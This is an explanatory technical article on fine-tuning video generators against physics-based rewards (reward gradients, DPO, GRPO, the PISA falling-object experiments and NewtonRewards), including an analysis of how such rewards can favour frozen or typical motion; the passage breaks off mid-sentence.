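# Training video generators with physics rewards: methods, reported gains and the avoidance of hard motion

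## How a video generator is trained against a physics reward

A video generator is a machine-learning model that produces video from a written description, a first image or a few opening frames. Generators now render skin, water and light convincingly but still get motion wrong. For example, a basketball bounces in mid-air, a hula hoop passes through a woman's body, or a jogger lands repeatedly on the same leg. Since 2024 researchers have tried to fix this by training generators further against a *physics reward*, a number that software computes from a generated video and that should rise as the video becomes more physically correct. The number may come from a tracker that follows an object from frame to frame, an estimate of how far each pixel moves, a physics simulator, or another neural network trained to score videos. Training adjusts the generator's weights so that its videos score higher.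 Whether the videos also become more correct depends on how the training works and what the reward measures.

### From noise to video

Most large generators share a three-stage design, described in *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training after the main training run. An encoder compresses a video into a much smaller array of numbers, a transformer processes that array, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The transformer learns through a method called flow matching.

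Let $x_0$ be the compressed form of a real video and $x_1$ an array of the same size filled with random noise. Training blends the two,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

with $t$ anywhere between 0 (clean video) and 1 (pure noise). The blend moves along a straight line from video to noise, and the direction of that line is the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$. The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the text prompt $c$, and outputs a guess $v_\theta$ at the velocity, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The loss is the average squared error of the guess:

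$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v - v_\theta(x_t, t, c) \big\|^2 .$$

To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise at $t=1$, then repeatedly computes the velocity $v_\theta$ and takes a small step in the opposite direction until $t=0$. With 50 equal steps, each step is $x_{t-0.02} = x_t - 0.02\,v_\theta$.

Motion takes shape very early in this process. In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked this in Wan2.1, an open text-to-video generator from Alibaba, using a prompt about a basketball falling onto a wooden floor and bouncing. They mapped which regions of each frame the network linked to the word "basketball". At step 1 of 50, the map was noise. By step 3 it showed several candidate positions, and around step 5 it settled on one position per frame. If the network settled early on an implausible position in one frame,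 that position suppressed better candidates in adjacent frames, and the ball in the finished video floated or froze. The version of the model with 14 billion weights was no better at physics than the one with 1.3 billion.

The loss has no term for gravity, momentum or solidity. It adds up errors over the whole array, so a ball that covers one per cent of the frame contributes little to it, however implausible the ball's path. In ordinary training, every $x_0$ is recorded footage and the loss is never applied to the generator's own videos, so a floating ball in a finished video does not increase the loss.

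In *VideoJAM*, Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a video generator's loss depends on the order of frames. They added noise to 35,000 training videos and computed the loss on each video twice, once with the frames in their original order and once with them shuffled. Shuffling barely changed the loss over the first 60 of 100 steps, counted from pure noise. A second experiment indicated that those same steps determine the coarse motion. The two studies used different models and step counts, but both indicate that an object's path is settled during the steps where the loss is least sensitive to the order of events.

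Video generators appear to learn some physics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier applied to a generator's internal states distinguished physically possible videos from impossible ones with about 81 per cent accuracy. The information arose inside the transformer and was absent from the compressed input. *Proprio* (2026) paired real videos with a generator's own physically flawed versions, and the generator's denoising error was lower for the real video in 82.2 per cent of pairs. Part of that difference may come from texture or sharpness rather than physics. *LikePhys* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the error on physically valid and invalid simulated videos. If generators do represent more physics than their videos show, a reward might only have to get them to use it, which would be far easier than teaching mechanics from nothing.

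### Reward gradients and preference pairs

The simplest way to improve a video generator's physics is supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Developers collect example videos of the desired kind, such as falling objects, and continue training the generator on them with the ordinary loss. Most physics-reward systems include such a stage, so some of their gains may come from fine-tuning rather than from the reward.

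Among the methods that do use a reward, the most direct treats it as one more layer at the end of the generator. Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024), in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*, worked this out for video in July 2024 under the name VADER. Given a reward $R(x_0, c)$ for a finished video and its prompt, they compute how the reward would change with each weight of the generator:

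$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \sum_{j} \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial \theta}.$$

$j$ counts denoising steps, and $x_j$ is the partly denoised video at step $j$. The left factor measures how a small change in $x_j$ affects the reward, and the right factor measures how a small change in the weights affects $x_j$. Training then adjusts the weights in the direction that raises $R$.

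The method is attractive because a gradient gives a separate correction for every pixel of every frame, whereas a plain score is one number for the whole video. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared VADER with DDPO, an earlier method that learns from the plain score, and found that VADER's lead after 100 training steps grew with the resolution of the video. However, every component of the reward must be differentiable, and the generation process must be kept in memory. VADER saves memory by decoding only some of the frames and by passing the gradient back through only the last $K$ denoising steps, with $K = 1$ in the experiments.

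If the basketball's path is fixed near step 5 of 50, a gradient that stops at the last step never reaches the step it should correct. All the steps share one set of weights, so an update computed at the last step also changes the early ones, but only indirectly. This hardly matters for VADER's own rewards, which mostly concerned visual appeal, agreement with the prompt and the presence of objects, but it might matter for a physics reward.

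Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no gradient from the reward, only a verdict on which of two videos is better. The verdict can come from a person, a formula or a judge model, and developers can collect the pairs in advance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, give the version for flow matching. Write $x^w$ for the preferred video and $x^l$ for the rejected one, and keep a frozen copy of the original generator, $v_{\text{ref}}$, for reference. For each video, let

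$$\Delta = \| v - v_\theta(x_t,t) \|^2 - \| v - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t) \|^2 ,$$

the amount by which the generator in training predicts that video worse than the frozen copy does. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\Big( -\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\big(\Delta^w - \Delta^l\big) \Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the generator must stay to its starting point. The loss falls when the generator predicts the preferred video better, relative to the frozen copy, than it predicts the rejected one.

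The loss depends only on the difference $\Delta^w - \Delta^l$, so it can fall even while the generator gets worse at both videos, provided it gets worse at the rejected one faster. The pair also doesn't show why one video was preferred, so if the preferred video is sharper as well as more correct, training reinforces both qualities. Liu and colleagues found that the exact derivation, in which $\beta$ shrinks as noise increases, led to visual artefacts and exploitation of the reward, and that a constant $\beta$ worked better.

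### Comparing videos in groups

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) began as a method for language models. The generator makes several videos for the same prompt, the reward scores each one, and training makes the choices that led to the above-average videos more probable. The reward can be any program that returns a number, differentiable or not, so GRPO can use trackers, simulators and judge models.

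Flow matching poses an obstacle, because its sampling is deterministic: the same starting noise always leads to the same video. GRPO has to know how probable each step was, in order to make it more or less so, and it has to try out alternatives. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, removed the obstacle for image generators by adding fresh noise at every step, together with a correction that compensates for it:

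$$dx_t = \Big[ v_t + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big( x_t + (1-t)\,v_t \big) \Big]\,dt + \sigma_t\,dw .$$

Time runs from 1 down to 0, and the final term adds fresh noise of strength $\sigma_t$. Setting $\sigma_t$ to zero recovers the deterministic process. The term with $\sigma_t^2$ keeps the overall distribution of images at each noise level the same as in the deterministic process. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve whose centre depends on the weights, so its probability is easy to calculate.

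For a group of $G$ videos with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of video $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

Suppose four videos earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, and the square root of 0.05 is a standard deviation of 0.224. The advantages are therefore −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (This divides by the group size, as Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, write the formula; dividing by one less gives slightly smaller values.)

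Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big( \min\big(\rho_t^i \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} \Big)\right],$$

in which $\rho_t^i$ is the probability of step $t$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that made the video. A positive advantage pushes the ratio above 1 and a negative one pushes it below. Clipping removes the incentive to move it further than $\varepsilon$ in a single update, and the last term penalises distance from the original generator.

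Because the advantage is relative, it doesn't measure absolute quality. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would produce the same four advantages as in the example. So if a prompt describes a hard collision and all four attempts fail, GRPO still reinforces the one with the highest reward, which may be the one in which hardly anything happens. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

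*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to video in the same month, with the same randomising step, on the generators HunyuanVideo and SkyReels-I2V. It starts all videos in a group from identical noise, because different starting noise made training unstable and led the generator to exploit the reward. Xue and colleagues left out the penalty term by default because they saw little difference without it, but in the *Flow-GRPO* experiments on human preference, outputs became less visually diverse without it. The need for the penalty probably depends on how easily a given reward can be exploited.

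The DanceGRPO paper also includes a rare side-by-side test of training methods, though on still images. From a starting human-preference score of 0.239, DPO reached 0.241, DDPO 0.297, a reward-gradient method called ReFL 0.357 and DanceGRPO 0.365. All the methods were trained to raise that score, so the results show how well each one raises a reward but are weak evidence of image quality. A method that raises rewards efficiently will also be efficient at exploiting flaws in a reward.

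GRPO has since become very common. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO. They also point to a weakness in the basic version, which gives every denoising step of a video the same advantage. If a ball lands in the right place, the early steps that set the overall structure get the same credit as the late steps that refine detail.

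### What the rewards measure

A reward can compare the generated video with a reference video, a real or simulated recording of the correct outcome. *PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives the generator the first five frames of a recording and measures how far its continuation strays from the rest. This makes sense only when there is one correct outcome. A rigid object's position and velocity in the opening frames determine its later path, at least in simple scenes. But many correct videos fit the prompt "a ball falls" alone, and a reward based on matching one of them would penalize the others.

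Other rewards test a physical law directly and need no recording for comparison. An object in free fall has constant acceleration, so its velocity should change by the same amount from each frame to the next, whatever height it fell from. This test applies to any video of a fall, but it checks only that acceleration is constant, so an object that stays at rest also passes because its acceleration is always zero.

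Learned judges are vision-language models, or models trained on human ratings, that score videos. They are popular because they cover scenes for which nobody has a formula. The judge in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* was trained on 182,000 comparisons between videos from 12 generators, in which annotators marked the better video for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues object that such feedback is subjective and too coarse to verify physics.

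The first two kinds of reward depend on estimators, networks that extract measurable quantities from pixels. Researchers built these networks for real footage, and each can fail in a different way on generated video.

Optical flow is an estimate of how far each pixel moves between two frames. The standard network, *RAFT* (Teed and Deng, 2020), takes two consecutive frames and returns a horizontal and a vertical displacement for every pixel. It is differentiable, so the gradient of a reward can pass through it. *RAFT* lists fast objects, occlusion, motion blur and surfaces without texture as the hard cases for optical flow in general. *GeoFlow* (2026) identifies another in generated video, where RAFT returns displacement when textures drift or objects deform between frames, although nothing in the scene has moved.

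Depth estimation recovers distance from the camera. The network in *Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) takes a single image and returns relative inverse depth, in which nearer points have larger values. For a point at distance $z$, the output is roughly $a/z + b$, with $a$ and $b$ unknown. (A further-trained version gives distances in metres.) Because the network processes each frame separately, $a$ and $b$ can change between frames. If the lighting or proportions flicker in a generated video, the depth estimates may then show a stationary ball approaching the camera.

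Mask tracking marks the pixels that belong to one object. *SAM 2* (2024) takes a click on the object in one frame and outputs a mask for every frame, and the average position of the mask's pixels gives the object's centre. The tracker can lose an object after a long occlusion, tracks thin, fast-moving objects poorly, and confuses neighbours that look alike, such as identical juggling balls. Generated objects sometimes vanish, merge or split. If the mask then jumps to a similar object, the computed path includes a jump that no object made. The successor, *SAM 3* (2025), discards tracks that its object detector fails to confirm over several frames, which should remove some of these errors.

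RAFT and SAM 2 are both less accurate when objects move fast or are occluded. They are therefore least reliable on the motion that is hardest to generate, and a slow object in plain view is easier to score well on for reasons unrelated to physics.

### Reward hacking and the measures that check for it

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In DanceGRPO's still-image experiments, training the image generator FLUX on a human-preference score alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372, but accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number and place, fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a second reward for agreement with the prompt brought GenEval accuracy back up to 0.687. A learned judge stays fixed while the generator keeps changing, so the generator can come to fit the judge's scoring patterns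 without moving objects any more faithfully. *MotionInsight* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own judge.

The main risk with physics rewards is motion collapse, in which the generated videos show less or slower movement as the reward rises. Prabhudesai and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024 for their training method, VADER. Some of its rewards score each frame separately, so a video of identical frames could score perfectly. They did not observe this, and they credit the model's original training with preventing it.

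Researchers therefore report other measures beside the reward. Trajectory error is the average distance, in pixels, between an object's centre in the generated video and in the reference:

$$\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| p^{\text{ref}}_{t,s} - p^{\text{gen}}_{t,s} \big\| ,$$

for $N$ objects over $T$ compared frames. Mask overlap, or IoU (intersection over union), is the area that the two silhouettes share divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match. For a small ball it drops to 0 as soon as the ball is off by its own width and stays there however much further it strays, while trajectory error keeps growing.

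Physics-IQ makes a similar comparison using filmed experiments. The generator receives the opening of each video and generates the rest, and the benchmark compares where, when and how much things move in the generated continuation with the real footage.

VideoPhy-2 scores videos without a reference, using ratings by people or by a trained judge. The ratings cover semantic adherence, which is how well a video shows what the prompt asked for, and physical commonsense, which is how well its events obey everyday physics. The two scores can differ widely. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the open generator Wan2.2 14B, which had no physics training, scored 0.64 on semantic adherence and 0.34 on physical commonsense.

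Dynamic Degree, from the general benchmark VBench, measures how much movement videos contain, whether or not the movement is correct. It is the obvious check for motion collapse, but it is calculated from RAFT's optical flow, so RAFT's errors affect the score. A wobbling background counts as movement, so a lower Dynamic Degree after training can mean either that the objects move less or that the background has stopped wobbling.

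## PISA, which compares generated falls with simulated ones

In March 2025 researchers at New York University and Intel Labs published *PISA Experiments* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2025), the first detailed test of rewards based on masks, optical flow and depth. It covers only one kind of motion, the fall of an object released in mid-air. The generator receives a single image of the hanging object and has to produce the fall, including any collision with things on the ground. PISA stands for Physics-Informed Simulation and Alignment and alludes to Galileo's experiment with falling objects.

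Free fall suits a first test because little can vary. PISA assumes that the object starts at rest, that only gravity acts on it as it falls, and that the camera stays still. A single image would not show the speed of an object that was already moving. A moving camera would spoil the measurements, which follow the object's silhouette across the frame.

### Real falls, and generators that froze

PisaBench, the accompanying benchmark, contains 361 real videos. About 15 volunteers hung household objects such as bottles, boxes and paper cups from a thin wire, mounted a phone on a tripod and filmed the drop at 120 frames per second. Each clip begins at the moment of release. The researchers marked the object by hand in the first frame and used SAM 2 to track its mask through the rest. They added 60 simulated videos, half with objects and backgrounds from the training data and half with new ones.

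Trajectory error, mask overlap (IoU) and Chamfer distance compare the generated object with the one in the reference video. Chamfer distance is the average distance from each point of one silhouette to the nearest point of the other, computed in both directions. Once the silhouettes no longer overlap, IoU stays at zero, but Chamfer distance still grows as they move apart. PISA gives trajectory errors as fractions rather than in pixels. *RigidBench* (2026), a later benchmark that adapts the three measures, describes trajectory error as normalised by height, so an error of 0.1 presumably means a tenth of the frame's height.

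Li and colleagues tested eight generators from that period, including OpenAI's Sora and Runway's Gen-3, and found trajectory errors between 0.138 and 0.187 on the real videos. In many cases the object never moved, and in some it drifted upwards. Open-Sora 1.2, the open generator they later trained, left the object hanging in all six sample videos they printed, so its error of 0.175 must come largely from objects that didn't move. Four newer generators did somewhat better without any physics training, with errors of 0.112 to 0.134 on the same 361 videos (Li and Chen, 2026, *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training*).

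### Fine-tuning first, then the reward

The training clips come from Kubric, a program that simulates and renders scenes. Each lasts two seconds (32 frames) and shows one to six objects falling from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres onto bare ground or a small pile of other objects. In the first stage, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Open-Sora on 5,000 of these clips with its ordinary loss. Using up to 20,000 clips gave no further improvement. A network trained from random weights on the same data did worse, so the fine-tuning evidently built on something Open-Sora had learned in its original training.

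The second stage, Object Reward Optimization, continues from the fine-tuned generator. The generator receives the first frame of a simulated fall and produces its own video $x'$, which the reward compares with the simulator's video $x$. There are three versions of the reward:

$$R_{\text{mask}} = \text{IoU}\big(M(x'), M(x)\big), \qquad R_{\text{flow}} = -\,\big|V(x') - V(x)\big|, \qquad R_{\text{depth}} = -\,\big|D(x') - D(x)\big| .$$

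$M$ is the mask of the falling object, $V$ the optical flow from RAFT, and $D$ the depth map from Depth Anything V2. The simulator supplies the exact mask for the reference video, and SAM 2 estimates the mask for the generated one. SAM 2 normally labels each pixel as either part of the object or not, which gives no useful gradient. PISA therefore applies a logistic function to SAM 2's raw scores to get a graded mask.

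For flow and depth, the same network processes the generated and simulated videos, so errors it makes on both partly cancel. Errors that occur only on generated footage, such as flow from drifting textures, remain. The depth formula also does not correct for the unknown scale and offset in Depth Anything's output, so a change in either lowers the reward.

The training method changes VADER in two ways. The reward uses a reference video, and the gradient passes back through all the denoising steps, whereas in VADER's experiments it passed through only the last. The gradient runs from the reward through the estimator to the pixels, through the decoder to the compressed video, then through every denoising step to the initial noise. It therefore reaches the early steps, where an object's path takes shape. This takes more computation. The reward stage trained on one video at a time, while supervised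 fine-tuning used batches of 128.

Fine-tuning beforehand probably matters a good deal for the flow reward. When the generated and reference objects do not overlap in a frame, a generated object that stays still produces flow error only where the reference object moves. One that falls at the correct speed but in the wrong place produces error at both objects' positions, about twice as much in total. The reward is therefore higher for a frozen object than for a badly mistimed one. A generator that already drops objects at nearly the right moment is less likely to learn to keep them still.

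### What the rewards changed

| Generator | Trajectory error, real videos | IoU, real videos | Trajectory error, unseen simulated objects | IoU, unseen simulated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| Fine-tuning, then mask reward | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| Fine-tuning, then flow reward | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
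| Fine-tuning, then depth reward | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, before any reward was applied. On real videos, fine-tuning reduced the trajectory error from 0.175 to 0.076, and the flow or depth reward then reduced it to 0.067. The reward contributed about 8 per cent of the total reduction and removed about 12 per cent of the error left after fine-tuning.

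On unseen simulated objects, the flow reward brought the object's centre closer to the correct path but lowered IoU from 0.129 to 0.071. The reward has no separate term for the object's outline, so an object with the wrong size or shape can still score well. Li and colleagues report that objects in their trained generator's videos sometimes became blurred and sometimes disappeared after a collision. Disappearance might even make the trajectory error look smaller, because an empty mask has no centre and the published formula gives no rule for such frames. If the evaluation skips them, a missing object lowers IoU without adding to the trajectory error.

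The mask reward had the opposite effect on these objects, raising IoU to 0.145 but also raising the trajectory error from 0.028 to 0.032. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because developers can choose a reward for the aspect of motion they want to improve. But the mask reward uses nearly the same formula as IoU, so a higher IoU after training on it is weak evidence of better physics. The unseen set also has only 30 videos, so the rise in trajectory error could be due to chance, though a near-halving of IoU is less likely to be.

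The original comparison sets each rewarded generator against the checkpoint from which it started, so it does not show whether further fine-tuning would have done as well as the reward. Li and Chen later ran a fairer comparison on four newer generators, with the same starting weights and the same number of updates for every method. All three rewards produced lower trajectory error on real videos than supervised fine-tuning did, on all four generators. On NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5 with 2 billion weights, for example, fine-tuning reduced the error from 0.120 to 0.094, while the mask, flow and depth rewards reduced it to 0.090, 0.087 and 0.085. The rewards used about 40 per cent more computing time on that generator, which may explain part of their small lead.

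The loss of IoU did not recur there. On real videos, IoU was 0.111 with the flow reward and 0.110 with fine-tuning. Motion did not collapse either, although no separate fine-tuning stage came before the reward training. Dynamic Degree was 40.7 before any training, 42.0 after fine-tuning, 43.2 after the flow reward, 42.4 after the depth reward and 40.6 after the mask reward.

A second retest was less favourable to the full recipe. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) applied both stages to Wan 5B with only 100 simulated clips, and the real-video error fell from 0.148 to 0.123. They also trained a small adapter (extra weights about one per cent the size of the generator) on the same clips without any reward, and it reached an error of 0.127.

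They then calculated the gravity implied by each generated fall, $g_{\text{eff}} = 2h/t^2$, from the height $h$ and the fall time $t$. The untrained generator averaged 1.81 m/s², the PISA recipe 4.07 and the adapter 6.43, compared with 9.81 on Earth. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the PISA run updated all the weights and used a lower resolution and fewer denoising steps to save computation. But it shows that a supervised method that needs little compute can achieve most of the recipe's gain on real videos and a larger gain in fall speed.

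### Heights and distances outside the training range

The training clips covered drops of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, with objects 1 to 3 metres from the camera. To see whether the generator had learned a general rule, Li and colleagues tested drops of up to 2.5 metres at distances of up to 5 metres. They measured timing error, the difference between the time of impact in the generated video and the correct fall time $\sqrt{2Y/g}$ for an object dropped from height $Y$. Impact is the first frame in which the object changes from moving down to moving up. If the correct time lies between that frame and the previous one, the error is zero.

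The average timing error was 0.091 seconds inside the training range and 0.187 seconds outside it. The larger error equals three frames of video, and the longest correct fall in the test lasts only 0.71 seconds. IoU dropped from 0.155 inside the range to 0.049 outside it. The project page for *PISA Experiments* lists the timing error inside the range as 0.049 seconds, which would mean the error almost quadrupled outside it rather than doubled. Either way, the generator seems to have learned what falls look like at familiar heights and distances better than how height, distance and time are related.

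The published account of the test doesn't identify which generator produced these results. The data release, *Pisa Experiments*, contains four checkpoints, one from fine-tuning alone and one for each reward. The trajectory error and Chamfer distance inside the range, 0.036 and 0.088, equal the fine-tuned checkpoint's scores on familiar simulated objects, but this is only a hint that it was the one tested, since the two sets of test videos differ. The result is therefore evidence against the training as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a reward makes a generator better or worse on unfamiliar falls.

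### Why one image allows many fall times

Even a perfect generator could not always match the reference, because one image does not determine how long an object takes to fall. Take a camera at height $c$ that points horizontally and has focal length $f$. An object appears at height $y$ above the centre of the image. If its distance from the camera is $Z$, then by similar triangles its real height above the ground is

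$$Y = c + \frac{y}{f}\,Z, \qquad \text{so it lands after} \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{2}{g}\Big(c + \frac{y}{f}\,Z\Big)} .$$

The image fixes $y$ but not $Z$. If the camera is 0.5 metres above the ground and $y/f$ is 0.25, a box 10 centimetres wide at a distance of 2 metres hangs 1 metre above the ground and lands after 0.45 seconds. A box 90 centimetres wide at 18 metres looks identical in the first frame, but it hangs 5 metres above the ground and lands after 1.01 seconds.

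In ordinary footage, familiar objects, shadows and surroundings give clues to distance. The ambiguity is also much smaller within PISA's training range. In the same example, distances of 1 to 3 metres give fall times of 0.39 to 0.50 seconds, a difference of about two frames. To study a stronger form of the problem, Li and colleagues built a separate set of 5,000 clips with one object, no shadows and distances from 2 to 18 metres. They rescaled and moved the object so that it looked the same in the first frame at every distance.

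If all distances between $Z_{\min}$ and $Z_{\max}$ are equally likely, the probability density of the fall time is

$$p(t \mid y) = \frac{g\,t}{(y/f)\,(Z_{\max} - Z_{\min})}$$

between the shortest and longest possible times, and zero elsewhere. Later landings are more probable because fall time grows with the square root of height. Each extra metre of distance adds less time than the one before, so the landing times crowd together towards the end.

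The researchers trained a generator on these clips, produced 128 videos from each of 50 images, and compared the landing times with the correct distribution. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found a mismatch for all 50 images. The individual falls were still plausible, since each path the researchers examined agreed with the height and distance implied by its landing time.

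This generator was not one of the four released checkpoints, and Li and colleagues describe no reward stage for it, so its failure is not evidence against the rewards. The result of 50 out of 50 also doesn't show how large the mismatch was. Li and Chen note that with 128 videos per image the test detects very small differences, and most generators fail it on most images.

The rewards can also penalize physically correct videos. Suppose the reference shows the near box from the example. After 0.45 seconds, that box has fallen 1 metre and reached the ground. The far box has also fallen 1 metre, but because it is nine times as far away, it has moved only a ninth as far across the image. A generated video of the far box would be correct, but all three rewards would lower its score.

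Averaging over many references does not remove the bias. In a simplified case, the reward is minus the gap between the generated and reference fall times, and distances from 2 to 18 metres are equally likely. A generator that reproduced the correct distribution would miss the reference by 0.181 seconds on average. One that made every object land after 0.78 seconds, the median, would miss by only 0.135 seconds and earn a higher reward. Li and Chen prove that, under any reward that compares one generated video with one recorded outcome, a generator can do no better than always produce the video with the highest expected score. This is because the expected reward is an average over the videos it produces, and an average can't exceed its highest value.

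They found signs of this in PISA's released checkpoints. They measured the spread of landing times as the width of the middle half of the distribution, divided by the width in simulation. This ratio was 0.81 for the fine-tuned checkpoint, 0.74 with the mask reward, 0.66 with the depth reward and 0.63 with the flow reward. The checkpoints were trained mainly on nearby objects, so a ratio below 1 was expected in a test with distances of up to 18 metres. But the reward stage narrowed the spread further, especially with the flow and depth rewards, which had also reduced the trajectory error most.

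Some of the drop from 0.076 to 0.067 on real videos may therefore come from favoring typical falls rather than from modeling gravity better. This narrowing can be avoided. Li and Chen trained Cosmos-Predict2.5 with a reward that also compares each video with others generated from the same image and lowers its score when they share its outcome. The generator kept 0.86 of the simulated spread, against 0.57 to 0.60 with PISA's rewards, and its trajectory error on real videos, 0.089, was within the range achieved with PISA's rewards.

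Measuring something that does not depend on distance also avoids the ambiguity. Thozhiyoor and colleagues place two identical balls side by side, equally far from the camera, and release them together from heights $h_1$ and $h_2$. Their fall times should satisfy $t_1^2/t_2^2 = h_1/h_2$ whatever the scale of the scene, the frame rate or the strength of gravity. The untrained generators failed this test too. In Wan 5B's videos, the upper ball covered the lower ball's falling distance about four frames too quickly on average, and the adapter reduced the discrepancy to about one frame. Slow playback or a misjudged distance would affect both balls equally, so neither can explain the error.

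The distribution problem extends beyond falling objects. *PAWBench* (2026) tested eleven current generators on scenes with several possible outcomes, and none consistently matched the correct probabilities while covering the range of valid outcomes. Fine-tuning changed how often each outcome occurred but did not reliably make those frequencies correct.

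## NewtonRewards, which penalises departures from constant acceleration

PISA's rewards compare each generated fall with one simulated fall, so they can lower the score of a video that shows a different but equally correct fall. A reward that tests a law of motion directly would avoid this. In December 2025, Le, Zhu and colleagues proposed one called NewtonRewards in *What about gravity in video generation?*, which penalises a generated video if an object's acceleration changes. But when they trained a generator on this penalty alone, objects slowed down or vanished. The full method therefore adds a second reward that, like PISA's, compares each video with a simulated one.

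### From constant acceleration to a penalty

An object's acceleration stays constant as long as the forces on it do. If air resistance is negligible, this covers falls, throws and slides down a ramp. Let $v_t$ be the object's velocity at frame $t$, $a$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between frames. Then

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + a\,\Delta t .$$

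Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the acceleration:

$$v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1} = 0 .$$

RAFT supplies the optical flow $\phi_t$, the displacement between frame $t$ and the next frame, which equals $v_t\,\Delta t$. The penalty is the squared size of the same expression in terms of flow:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{kinematic}} = \big\| \phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1} \big\|^2 .$$

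The expression inside the bars is the residual. As in PISA, training uses the gradient of this quantity to update the generator.

The formula no longer contains $a$, so it can be applied without knowing the strength of gravity, the height of the fall or the distance to the camera. The near and far boxes from the PISA example can both satisfy it while they fall. But so can an object that falls at a tenth of the correct acceleration, drifts upwards at a steady speed or hangs in mid-air.

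Newton's laws also apply to motion in space, but RAFT measures motion in the image. For an object at distance $Z$ from a camera with focal length $f$, the two differ by the factor $f/Z$. This factor stays nearly constant if the object moves sideways past a fixed camera, which is how Le and colleagues filmed their simulated scenes. But an object thrown towards the camera at constant speed would seem to accelerate in the image.

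### Flow at a fixed pixel

The derivation follows a single object, but the formula combines whole maps from RAFT, which give a displacement for every pixel. A moving object covers some pixels in one map but not in the next. At those pixels, the formula compares the object's motion with the background's.

Le and colleagues compute the loss over the entire frame and describe no step that tracks the object from frame to frame. Their reasoning is that the background and camera are still, so all the flow comes from the object. The project page for *What about gravity in video generation?* likewise shows the residual as a map, averaged over all 32 frames of a video.

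A small worked example, which is not from the paper, shows what follows if the training code matches this description. A one-pixel object moves one pixel to the right per frame across a still background. Its speed is constant and its acceleration is zero, so it obeys the law exactly. The horizontal flow at three neighbouring pixels is:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous flow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
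| Present flow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next flow | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Next − 2 × present + previous | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The squares of the bottom row add up to 6. If the calculation followed the object, the flow would be 1 each time, and the residual would be 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. A frozen or missing object gives 0 at every pixel, so a still video gets the best possible score. For an object that moves $s$ pixels per frame, the sum is $6s^2$, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the penalty. PISA's flow reward also works at fixed pixels, but it compares them with a reference video, so an exact copy of the correct motion gets the best possible score.

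The formula works as intended for larger objects at any pixel that the object covers in all three maps. Such pixels exist only if the object moves less than half its width per frame. Le and colleagues use 16 frames per second, so an object thrown at 4 metres per second travels 25 centimetres between frames and would have to be more than 50 centimetres wide to have such pixels. For most household objects thrown at that speed, the whole penalty would come from their movement itself.

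Even if the reward tracked the object perfectly, it would still penalise impacts, because acceleration is not constant there. Suppose a ball's downward speed grows from 2 to 4, 6 and 8 pixels per frame, and the ball then bounces up at 4, slowing to 2 and 0. Its squared residuals add up to 392. The total would be 164 if the ball stopped dead on the ground, and zero if it never fell. Le and colleagues describe no exception for bounces or collisions, so the simulator's own video of a bouncing object would not get a perfect score.

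### What the "mass" term measures

The second reward uses V-JEPA 2, a video encoder from Meta that learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of videos. (Features are the numbers with which such a network represents its input.) The encoder produces features $z_t^{\text{gen}}$ for the generated video and $z_t^{\text{sim}}$ for a simulated reference, and the penalty is the average squared distance between them:

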